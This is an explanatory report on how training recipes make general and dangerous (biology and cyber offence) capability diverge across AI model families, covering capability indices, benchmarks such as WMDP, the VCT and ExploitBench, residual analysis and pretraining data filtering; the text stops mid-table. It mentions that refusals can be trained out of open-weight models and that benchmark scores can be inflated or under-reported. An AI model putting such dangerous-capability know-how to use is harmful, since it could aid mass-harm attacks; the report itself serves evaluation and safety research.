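# How training recipes make general and dangerous capability diverge across AI model families

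## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out tasks on a computer. Developers and governments test these models for general ability and for dangerous capabilities, which are skills that could help someone cause mass harm. Most dangerous-capability testing concerns biology and cyber offence. Newer models tend to score higher on both kinds of test. *Decoupling* occurs when general ability doesn't fully account for dangerous capability, so that models with equal general scores differ in dangerous capability by more than chance would explain.

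*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) gives a small example of general and dangerous capability diverging. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, and reports several models' scores on the same tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 from the American company Anthropic scored 90.9%. Each score has an uncertainty of two points, so the test does not distinguish the two models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, with an uncertainty of about one point.

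GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it. Opus 4.8 is a closed model, so outsiders can use it only through an interface that Anthropic controls. The two also belong to different model families. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share much of their data and training. Equal marks on one science test do not prove that two models have equal general ability, and a single pair proves little about models in general. The pair still raises the question of how far such gaps result from the training recipe, which is the developer's choices of pretraining data, filtering, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and use of other models' outputs.

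### How a model is made

A model consists of billions of numerical parameters, also called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds it trillions of words of web pages, books, papers and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text (a token). The model learns most of what it knows about the world at this stage, so a developer who wants it to know less virology can remove dual-use papers from the text beforehand. This is called pretraining data filtering. If it works as intended, filtering produces deliberate decoupling, in which the model still learns chemistry and algebra but not a narrow band of hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that users may put the knowledge back by training the finished model further.

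Contamination can occur at the same stage, when a developer's software collects benchmark questions and their answers from the web along with other training data. The model later scores well on questions it was trained on. Testers guard against this with held-out benchmarks, whose questions were never public.

After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of example requests and good responses. Fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant, and usually teaches it to refuse harmful requests. It is called distillation when the example responses come from another, usually stronger, model, known as the teacher. A student model trained this way can learn only from the outputs its developer collected. If those were mostly mathematics and ordinary programming, the student might come close to its teacher in those areas but fall well short of it in writing exploits.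 Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The suggestion is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of on examples. The model tries a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the better grades. Reasoning reinforcement learning rewards correct results after extended reasoning, mostly in mathematics and code, because a computer can check those results easily. Carter Musheno, writing for CSIS, a Washington policy institute, argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that this favours progress in skills that are easy to validate, especially coding. Hacking is close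 to coding, while a virology protocol takes a laboratory and some weeks to test. On this argument, heavy reinforcement learning should raise cyber capability faster than biological capability.

A developer can also use the method to train a dangerous skill directly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes how Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities.

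Benchmark-targeted tuning is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on the kind of tasks a benchmark uses, though not necessarily on the benchmark's own questions. The model does get better at that kind of task, but the gain may not carry over to others. This matters for decoupling because a model with an inflated general score will look weak in dangerous capability next to others with the same score, even if nobody removed any dangerous skill from it. Filtering can produce the same pattern in a table of results, but it also makes the model safer, which benchmark-targeted tuning does not.

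### General-capability scores

No single benchmark can measure general ability for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that each test covers a limited range of difficulty, so very weak models all score near 0% and very strong ones all score near 100%, however much the models within each group differ. GPQA Diamond is close to that ceiling, since several models score above 90%.

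The usual remedy is to combine many tests into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects benchmark results from its own runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. A plain average would be misleading, because few models have been run on every test and a 60% on a hard test indicates more ability than a 60% on an easy one. Educational testers had the same problem with pupils who had taken different exams. Their solution, item response theory (IRT), estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together.

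Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation. Every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises with capability around that point. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on the same scale, because their results show which benchmark is harder and by how much.

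The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places other models relative to them, with a range of uncertainty. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. CAISI uses a related method that assigns a difficulty to each individual question, and fits separate scales for overall capability and cyber.

The formula also predicts a model's score on a test. Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 scored 60% on ARC-AGI, where the formula predicts 72%. Its residual, the actual score minus the predicted one, would be minus 12 points. Residuals can be calculated for dangerous capability in the same way. One fits a trend that predicts the dangerous score from the general score, using a group of models with known scores of both kinds (the calibration set), and then measures how far another model lies above or below that trend. Decoupling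 appears as a systematic residual, meaning one that recurs across tests or across the models of a family.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture everything a model can do. Epoch AI adds that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. The general index also has a gap in cyber offence, because it includes almost no cybersecurity tests. *Domain-specific ECI* had to add 34 cyber benchmarks and refit the scale to produce a separate Cyber ECI. Having separate scores is useful for studying decoupling because they rest on largely different evidence and the calculation does not force them to agree.

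### What the dangerous-capability tests measure

The oldest widely used test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a public set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing a manual for attackers, Li and colleagues had experts write questions about knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge, leads up to it or forms part of it, and remove anything sensitive. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't show that a model could help one, because it may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order.

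The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is closer to practical laboratory work. Its questions describe laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, often with an image, and the model must work out why. The question writers tried to choose problems whose answers are not on the internet. Expert virologists with web access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider the VCT much more informative than WMDP, many of whose questions seemed to them like quiz questions.

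Developers do not always run the full VCT. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used only the 101 questions that need no image, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that its text-only results do not cover the complete benchmark. VCT scores from two developers may therefore be based on different questions.

The VCT does not test physical laboratory work. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which access to mid-2025 models did not significantly affect whether people completed the multi-stage work.

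Cyber tests can be more realistic, because the whole activity takes place on computers. In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a secret string (the flag) in a system with a security weakness, and the model must find and use the weakness to retrieve the string. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a large set of these self-contained puzzles, which it calls its narrow cyber suite. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* rates each one by how long a human expert would need, from minutes up to 12 hours.

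*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets the vulnerable program, the patch that repairs it, and up to 300 turns of thinking and tool use. Each attempt is graded on 16 steps, from reaching the faulty line, through causing a crash, to running code of the attacker's choice. Earlier benchmarks often counted a crash as success, but the publicly available models in this study routinely caused crashes and almost never reached the last step. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public, reached it on 18 of the 41 flaws. An ExploitBench percentage is the share of steps reached, so GLM-5.2's 21.4% does not mean that it broke into a fifth of the targets. In a later government test, described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did not complete a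 full exploit on any of them.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which the model must carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 hosts and involves a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The range has no active defenders, so it is easier to attack than a well-defended company's network.

WMDP and the VCT test knowledge through separate questions. ExploitBench and the ranges test whether a model can carry out a long task, where an early mistake can spoil hours of work unless the model notices and recovers from it. Capture-the-flag tasks fall in between. How a model compares with others can depend on the type of test, even within one field. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the narrow suite and like the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. AISI treats the range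 result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the tests cannot show whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain planning. The same uncertainty applies to the comparison between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, because GPQA Diamond is a question-and-answer test in science and ExploitBench is a long task in cyber offence, so the two differ in length as well as subject.

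### Capability, willingness and elicitation

A model may be able to do something and still refuse. Willingness is how often it complies with harmful requests, and it depends on the developer's safeguards, which are refusals trained into the model and separate filters run around it. A refusal on a capability test usually counts as a failure, so a cautious model can look incapable.

CAISI dealt with this by testing closed models with the surrounding filters switched off, though it left the trained refusals in place. Refusals do not explain the low ExploitBench score of GLM-5.2, which never refused in a separate check on ten of the tasks. Any refusals from Opus 4.8 would have lowered its score and narrowed the gap between the two models. Willingness also varies with wording. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with a plainly malicious purpose but helped with exploit development when the user stated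 no such purpose. Refusals offer much less protection in open-weight models, because a user who has the weights can train the refusals away or delete them.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, further training or simply more tokens, and it can change scores considerably. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on several benchmarks, including cyber, and newer models generally scored higher at the large budgets. A fixed small budget can therefore understate the strongest models' abilities most. AISI knowingly accepts this in its narrow suite, where it caps each task at 2.5 million tokens because recent models would otherwise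 succeed too often for the suite to measure their ability. It allows 100 million tokens on its ranges.

Smaller choices in the test set-up also affect results. With Lee and Brumley's standard set-up, GPT-5.5 stopped one step short of running its own code on one browser flaw, but it succeeded on the same flaw with OpenAI's command-line tool. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lost 5 to 10% on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. The model's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4% in CAISI's July assessment to 24.4% in the later joint test by the American and British institutes, as The Decoder reported. That three-point difference is larger than the stated uncertainty of the first figure. A residual of that size may therefore come entirely from the set-up rather than from training.

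### Why anyone would predict a dangerous score

Most of what the public knows about the dangers of a closed model comes from the company that sells it. Ho and Berg note that developers have an incentive to test too little or understate the risks they find, since a worrying result brings extra safety requirements. When they compared eight companies in June 2025, Anthropic had reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI four for its models o3 and o4-mini. For xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, they knew of no published information on whether such tests had taken place. Results for one company's model on another company's test were also rarely available.

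Outsiders can get around this by predicting a closed model's dangerous-capability score. Anyone can run general and dangerous-capability tests on open-weight models and fit the trend between the two sets of scores. A closed model's general score is usually easy to find or measure, so an outsider can use the trend to predict its dangerous-capability score and compare that with the figure the developer has published. If the published figure is far below the prediction, there is reason to ask whether the developer tried hard enough to elicit the capability, counted refusals as failures, or left something out.

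An honest developer that filtered dual-use biology out of its pretraining data should also report an unusually low virology score, and an outsider relying on the trend would suspect it because of this responsible choice. The check works only if the relation between general and dangerous capability holds across training recipes, or if the outsider knows enough about the recipe to correct for its effect.

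The trend can also err in the other direction. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder towards benchmarks. If so, the general scores in the calibration set overstate those models' ability, and the trend will predict too little dangerous capability for a closed model whose score isn't inflated in this way. A developer could then under-report dangerous capability by a fair margin and still match the prediction.

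## What tables of benchmark scores show about a common factor and its exceptions

Anyone who predicts a model's dangerous-capability score from its general score assumes that skills rise and fall together. The easiest way to check this assumption is to take a table of models' benchmark scores and calculate how closely the benchmarks correlate. Researchers have found a strong common factor in every table they checked this way, but part of it comes from putting old and new models in the same table.

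### The common factor and what it leaves out

Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between every pair of 17 benchmarks that had at least five models with scores on both. Rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test.

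Principal component analysis summarizes the whole table at once instead of comparing benchmarks in pairs. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, meaning the differences between models. The second is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variance. With twelve benchmarks, the first component would account for all the variance if they all measured the same thing, and about a twelfth of it if they had nothing in common.

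A single common factor usually accounts for most of the variance in benchmark scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used scores from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model under one test set-up. Across 96 model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. (A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once.) *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for a single factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Its scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so it confirms Zhu's result less strongly than a study using independent scores would.

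Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a lower figure, about half. Its table is more varied, with tests of video understanding, computer use and a factory-building game as well as the usual mathematics and code. It also has many missing scores, which Epoch AI estimated from similar models.

The second component in that analysis, which is more interesting for decoupling, gives positive weight to long tasks that a model carries out with tools and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, which is how it got the name "Claudiness". When Epoch AI compared the components with those of random tables of the same shape, this one was only borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise.

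Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the residuals of their one-number scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. Neither analysis covers dangerous skills, but both suggest that residuals can vary by model family even on ordinary benchmarks.

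To test how well a general score predicts a benchmark left out of it, Zhu hid four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, one at a time, and predicted each from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations, or roughly half the usual spread between models. Using three factors instead of one average raised the explained share to 81% and cut the error to 0.43. The three factors did better with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. A second or third dimension therefore seems to exist, but it adds little to the prediction.

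An outsider predicting virology scores from a general index should expect larger errors than these, because the index contains no virology troubleshooting. When Zhu held out one professional-work benchmark, the predictors still included the other three.

### The 2024 evidence on hazardous knowledge

The tables above contain few or no tests of dangerous capability, but an older study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), includes some. It examined which safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability, since a developer could otherwise present ordinary progress as progress in safety. The study covered 24 base models, which had only been pretrained, and 22 chat models, which had also been fine-tuned. The researchers used a principal component analysis of 14 general benchmarks to give each model a capability score, then correlated that score with results on a range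 of safety tests.

They set the signs so that a higher score always meant a safer model, so a negative correlation with capability means that more capable models tend to know more hazardous material or do more harmful things. The correlations were strongly negative for all three parts of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking.

| Hazard benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
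|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | −0.91 | −0.87 |
| WMDP chemistry | −0.88 | −0.86 |
| WMDP cyber | −0.86 | −0.87 |
| CyberSecEval 2, exploitation | −0.31 | −0.49 |
| CyberSecEval 2, refusing to help with attacks | −0.25 | +0.55 |

Among the models of 2024, general ability predicted hazardous knowledge well. It was a much weaker predictor of performance on the exploitation tasks in CyberSecEval 2, a suite of cyber tests. Carrying out an attack may have depended less on general ability than knowing about one did, or most models of the time may have been too weak for the test to separate them. The last row measures willingness to comply, which correlated negatively with general ability because fine-tuning had taught the more capable chat models to refuse. The WMDP results show that these models still had the hazardous knowledge.

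The high correlation with WMDP biology is not surprising, because several of the 14 general benchmarks are also multiple-choice knowledge tests, and one, MedQA, consists of medical exam questions. WMDP also tests textbook knowledge, as Ho and Berg point out, so its correlation of −0.87 does not apply to the practical laboratory problems in the VCT.

Even with a correlation of 0.87, models with the same general score can differ in hazardous knowledge. If 0.87 is treated as an ordinary correlation r, the spread in hazardous knowledge among these models would be about half the spread among all models, since √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.49.

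### Why old and new models together inflate the correlation

A table that mixes models from different years can show a strong correlation between skills that are unrelated among models from the same year. Suppose that skill in chemistry and skill in hacking vary independently among models released in the same year, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that both averages rise together from year to year, with a standard deviation of 10 points between years. The correlation across the mixed table is the shared variance divided by the total variance, or 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, although chemistry scores don't predict hacking scores at all within a single year.

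Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. METR's Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, includes results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. The safetywashing study has a similar weakness because its models vary widely in size. Its capability score correlated at 0.96 with the logarithm of training compute, so the WMDP correlations may largely reflect that bigger models know more about everything.

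Researchers can subtract the part of each score that release date or size predicts and correlate what remains. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for release date with 19 models and five benchmarks. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Scores on school mathematics problems and short programming tasks still correlated at 0.90, but scores on school mathematics and GPQA's graduate science questions correlated at only 0.47.

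Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for the number of parameters instead, using 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative.

Zhu could not adjust for size, because developers of frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) mostly keep parameter counts secret. Release date alone explained about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for release date cut that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty interval for this drop includes zero, but counting each base model once gave a larger drop of 24 percentage points.

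Subtracting the date trend also removes real progress, as Zhu points out, since newer models are better. The adjusted figures are still the relevant ones for an outsider who wants to know whether a developer's new model is unusually dangerous or safe for its general score, because the natural comparison is with other models of about the same date and score. A common factor remains after the adjustment in all three studies, but it is weaker than in the raw tables.

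The common factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer split the models by period and found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models trained for extended reasoning. This would fit the idea that reasoning reinforcement learning improves some skills more than others. But as Krakauer says, four models are far too few to establish it. Newer models also score so close to the maximum on some older tests that those tests no longer separate them properly.

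### One deep ability or many separate purchases

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers increase spending on all the skills at once.

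Psychologists have argued over the same two possibilities for more than a century. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence explains this. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations arise if the tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. Krakauer therefore separates the correlations, which are well established in people and in language models, from the claim that they have a single cause.

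If a single underlying ability drives every benchmark score, dangerous skills come with general skill whether or not the developer wants them. A model never trained on hacking would still become good at it once it was good enough at everything else. Residuals, the gaps between a model's actual scores and those its general ability predicts, would be small and wouldn't follow model families. A trend fitted to some developers' models would also hold for the others. It would be hard to keep virology scores low by filtering training data without lowering general ability too.

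If developers have to train each skill separately, whether a model has a dangerous skill depends on whether its developer trained that skill or a closely related one. Many customers pay for good programming, which is closely related to hacking, but fewer pay for help with a failed virus culture. Models from companies that concentrate on code should then have high cyber scores, while biology scores should vary with each company's interest in biology. A trend that predicts dangerous capability from general capability could look reliable for years and then fail for a new developer with different priorities. On the other hand, removing a dangerous skill should do little damage to the rest of the model, which wouldn't depend on it.

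Epoch AI counts the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding with tools and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though that is also compatible with considerable transfer between skills. The common factor that remains after adjusting for date doesn't settle the matter, because in any given month a richer developer can buy more of every skill than a poorer one, which produces a common factor in the contingent world too.

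Epoch AI proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and testing whether scores on it follow general capability. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot tell what is unusual for it. A held-out virology test is fairly close to such a benchmark for models whose developers do no business in biology.

### CAISI's scale and its overlap with cyber

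The US government's tests are among the few that cover general and cyber skills with one set-up, so their scoring method matters here. CAISI uses the simplest form of item response theory. Each model has an ability θ, each question or task has a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

This is the Epoch Capabilities Index formula without the slopes. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds by ten and a 200-point advantage multiplies them by about three.

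CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, an overall score of 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 a score of 999. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time. The formula behind these scores gives the higher-scoring model better odds on every task, so it doesn't allow for a model that is strong in one subject and weak in another. Yet DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, with 97%, 96% and 96% against 92%, 95% and 94%. The tests have only 30 to 58 problems each, so this may be chance. If it isn't, the overall score for DeepSeek's model falls between a higher ability in mathematics and a lower one elsewhere.

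The overall score is also a poor baseline for judging cyber decoupling, because it includes cyber. In the DeepSeek report, CAISI gave equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Even if the five domain scores were uncorrelated and had equal variance, an overall score computed as their plain average would correlate with the cyber score at 1/√5, or about 0.45.

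The overlap also understates any real gap. If a model is 100 points better at cyber than at the other four domains, its overall score rises by 20 points, so the difference between cyber and overall is only 80. Cyber's share of the overall score also varies. The results table in CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 leaves out abstract reasoning and has four domains, so with equal weights cyber would make up a quarter. CAISI has a separate cyber scale, but its overall scale still includes cyber, so a clean comparison requires recalculating the general score without the cyber tests.

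Epoch AI's general index has almost no cyber tests, so comparing it with the separate Cyber ECI mostly avoids this problem. However, Epoch AI scales each domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the comparison cannot show whether models as a whole are improving faster at hacking than at other things. It can show that one model or family is ahead of the others in cyber, which is what the study of decoupling needs.

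### The accounting of a residual

The mistakes one can make with a residual are easier to see in symbols. Let G* be a model's true general ability and G the general score in a published table. Contamination or benchmark-targeted tuning can raise the score above the ability by an amount c, the inflation:

G = G* + c.

The dangerous-capability score D depends on what the model can really do, so it follows G*:

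D = a + bG* + k + error.

Here a and b are the starting level and slope of the trend from general to dangerous capability, and k is a gain or loss specific to the dangerous domain, such as a loss from filtering. The error is random and can be large. For example, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, but had to estimate its overall cyber ability from the 41 tasks of ExploitBench alone, and reported a wider range of uncertainty for it than for other models.

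An outsider knows G but not G*, and so predicts a + bG, which equals a + bG* + bc. Subtracting the prediction from D gives

residual = k − bc + error.

Inflated scores and a real loss of dangerous skill therefore push the residual in the same direction. We can see this by comparing a model with filtered training data to one with inflated scores, assuming a = 0, b = 1 and no error.

| | Filtered model | Inflated model |
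|---|---|---|
| True general ability G* | 150 | 144 |
| Inflation c | 0 | 6 |
| Published general score G | 150 | 150 |
| Domain-specific term k | −6 | 0 |
| Dangerous-capability score D | 144 | 144 |
| Residual from published scores | −6 | −6 |
| Score on a held-out general test | 150 | 144 |
| Residual from the held-out test | −6 | 0 |

The two models have identical published scores, but a held-out general test distinguishes them. The filtered model scores 150 on it and still has a residual of −6, which is *real decoupling* because k is not zero. The inflated model scores 144 and its residual disappears, so its decoupling was only *apparent*. A difference of 6 points on the Epoch index is nearly a third of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

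The two models are equally dangerous as they stand, but only the filtered one would be evidence that a developer can keep general ability while removing a dangerous skill. The filtered model also carries a risk that the inflated one doesn't, because a user could train the missing biology back in and raise its dangerous score to 150, whereas the inflated model has no missing biology to restore.

With a held-out score H, an outsider can estimate inflation as G − H and the domain-specific term k as D − a − bH. Errors in the test scores affect both estimates. If b = 1 and the held-out and dangerous-capability scores have independent uncertainties of 4 and 3 points, the estimate of k is uncertain by √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, so a real loss of 6 would be barely larger than the uncertainty. The held-out test also has to be broad, because a private test of programming alone would make a model that is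 weak at programming look inflated.

A residual is relative to the calibration set. If the models in that set have an average inflation of c̄ and an average domain-specific term of k̄, the fitted line absorbs both, and another model's residual is (k − k̄) − b(c − c̄) + error. Suppose the calibration models are all inflated by 6 points and b is 1. A model with uninflated scores and no special training will then have a residual of +6 and look unusually dangerous for its general score.

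The formula gives an expected sign for each suspected cause. The signs below are hypotheses, based on how each kind of training works.

| Suspected cause | What changes | Expected residual |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering biology out of pretraining data | k falls in biology | Negative in biology, near zero in cyber |
| Distillation on a teacher's mathematics and ordinary code | k falls wherever the teacher's outputs lack the skill | Negative, often in several fields |
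| Reasoning reinforcement learning in mathematics and code | k rises in cyber | Positive in cyber, near zero or negative in biology |
| Direct training on cyber tasks | k rises in cyber | Positive in cyber only |
| Contamination by general benchmarks, or tuning towards them | c rises | Negative in every dangerous field |
| Contamination by a dangerous-capability benchmark | D rises without the skill | Positive on that benchmark only |
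| Refusals or weak elicitation on the dangerous test | D falls without a loss of skill | Negative on the affected tests |

The last two causes, contamination and refusals, affect the dangerous-capability test. In the formula they look like changes in k even though the model's skill has not changed, so a held-out general test does not reveal them. Testers need a private dangerous-capability test to detect contamination and better elicitation to get past refusals.

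When no held-out test exists, comparing several dangerous fields helps explain a low residual. An inflated general score lowers the residuals in both biology and cyber, while filtering biology data should lower only the biology residual. The comparison isn't conclusive, because distillation could also lower both. Causes can offset each other too. If a model gained 6 points in cyber from reinforcement learning and its general score was inflated by 6 points, its cyber residual would be zero.

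### Limits of correlational evidence

None of these studies can identify the cause of a residual. Claude models differ from OpenAI's in their training data, reinforcement learning, size and release dates, and a component that separates the two families could come from any of these. Kearns could adjust for size only because developers publish the parameter counts of open models. No table has columns for how much biology data a developer filtered out or whose outputs it trained on, and most developers of closed models don't disclose this. Zhu makes the same point about release date, which is a proxy for everything that changed in newer models.

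The evidence is also thinnest for the most capable models. Zhu's leaderboard had 548 configurations, but only 96 had results on all twelve benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that few models have done well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so the difficulty estimates for those benchmarks are uncertain and probably too high. Epoch AI lists an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview with a Cyber ECI but no general ECI, so nobody can calculate its residual on that scale.

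Counting models overstates the evidence further. Ten Claude models provide a lot of evidence about Anthropic's training recipe but little about how recipes differ in general. The number of developers matters more for that, and only a handful work at the frontier. A trend extended to a model stronger than any in the calibration set has no observations in that range to support it. Testing whether a particular ingredient causes decoupling requires training models that differ only in that ingredient.

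## Experiments that remove biology or cyber knowledge from training data

Pretraining data filtering is the easiest part of a training recipe to isolate. Researchers train several models from scratch with the same design, size and amount of text, but remove material on one subject from some models' training data. If a filtered model does worse on that subject and equally well on everything else, the missing text is almost certainly the cause, because the only other explanation is chance variation between training runs. In the residual formula, this experiment measures the domain-specific term k while holding score inflation constant.

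### A keyword list followed by a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of filtering dangerous biology out of training data. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, wanted to train a model that never learned the kind of knowledge the WMDP biology questions test.

The researchers started from 24,453 scientific papers that the WMDP team had collected as examples of threat-related biology. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, listed scientific terms in the training portion of these papers that rarely occur in general writing, then checked whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if threat-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "viral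 assembly".

A program then searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training set. Searching for fixed strings takes little compute, which matters with 410 million documents, but it also flags many harmless documents, because a page about vaccine research can easily contain two of the terms. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the search flagged 98% of the threat-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related.

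The classifier is meant to keep such pages in the training data. It is a small model, ModernBERT, that reads each flagged document and estimates the probability that it is threat-related. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of their expert-labelled examples were journal papers, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same content outside journals. They set the threshold at about 1% because they preferred losing some harmless biology to missing something dangerous. Building and running both filtering stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

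O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from web text and the last 50 billion from a richer mixture with more science. The "strong filter" uses only the keyword list and discards every document it flags, which is 8.4% of documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. The "weak filter" is the same in the first phase but adds the classifier in the second, where it removes 5.0%. The filtered models were trained twice on some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount.

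A test-taker can score 46% on the usual WMDP biology test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers made two stricter versions. The multiple-choice version leaves out questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The cloze version presents each answer to the model separately and counts the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

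| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
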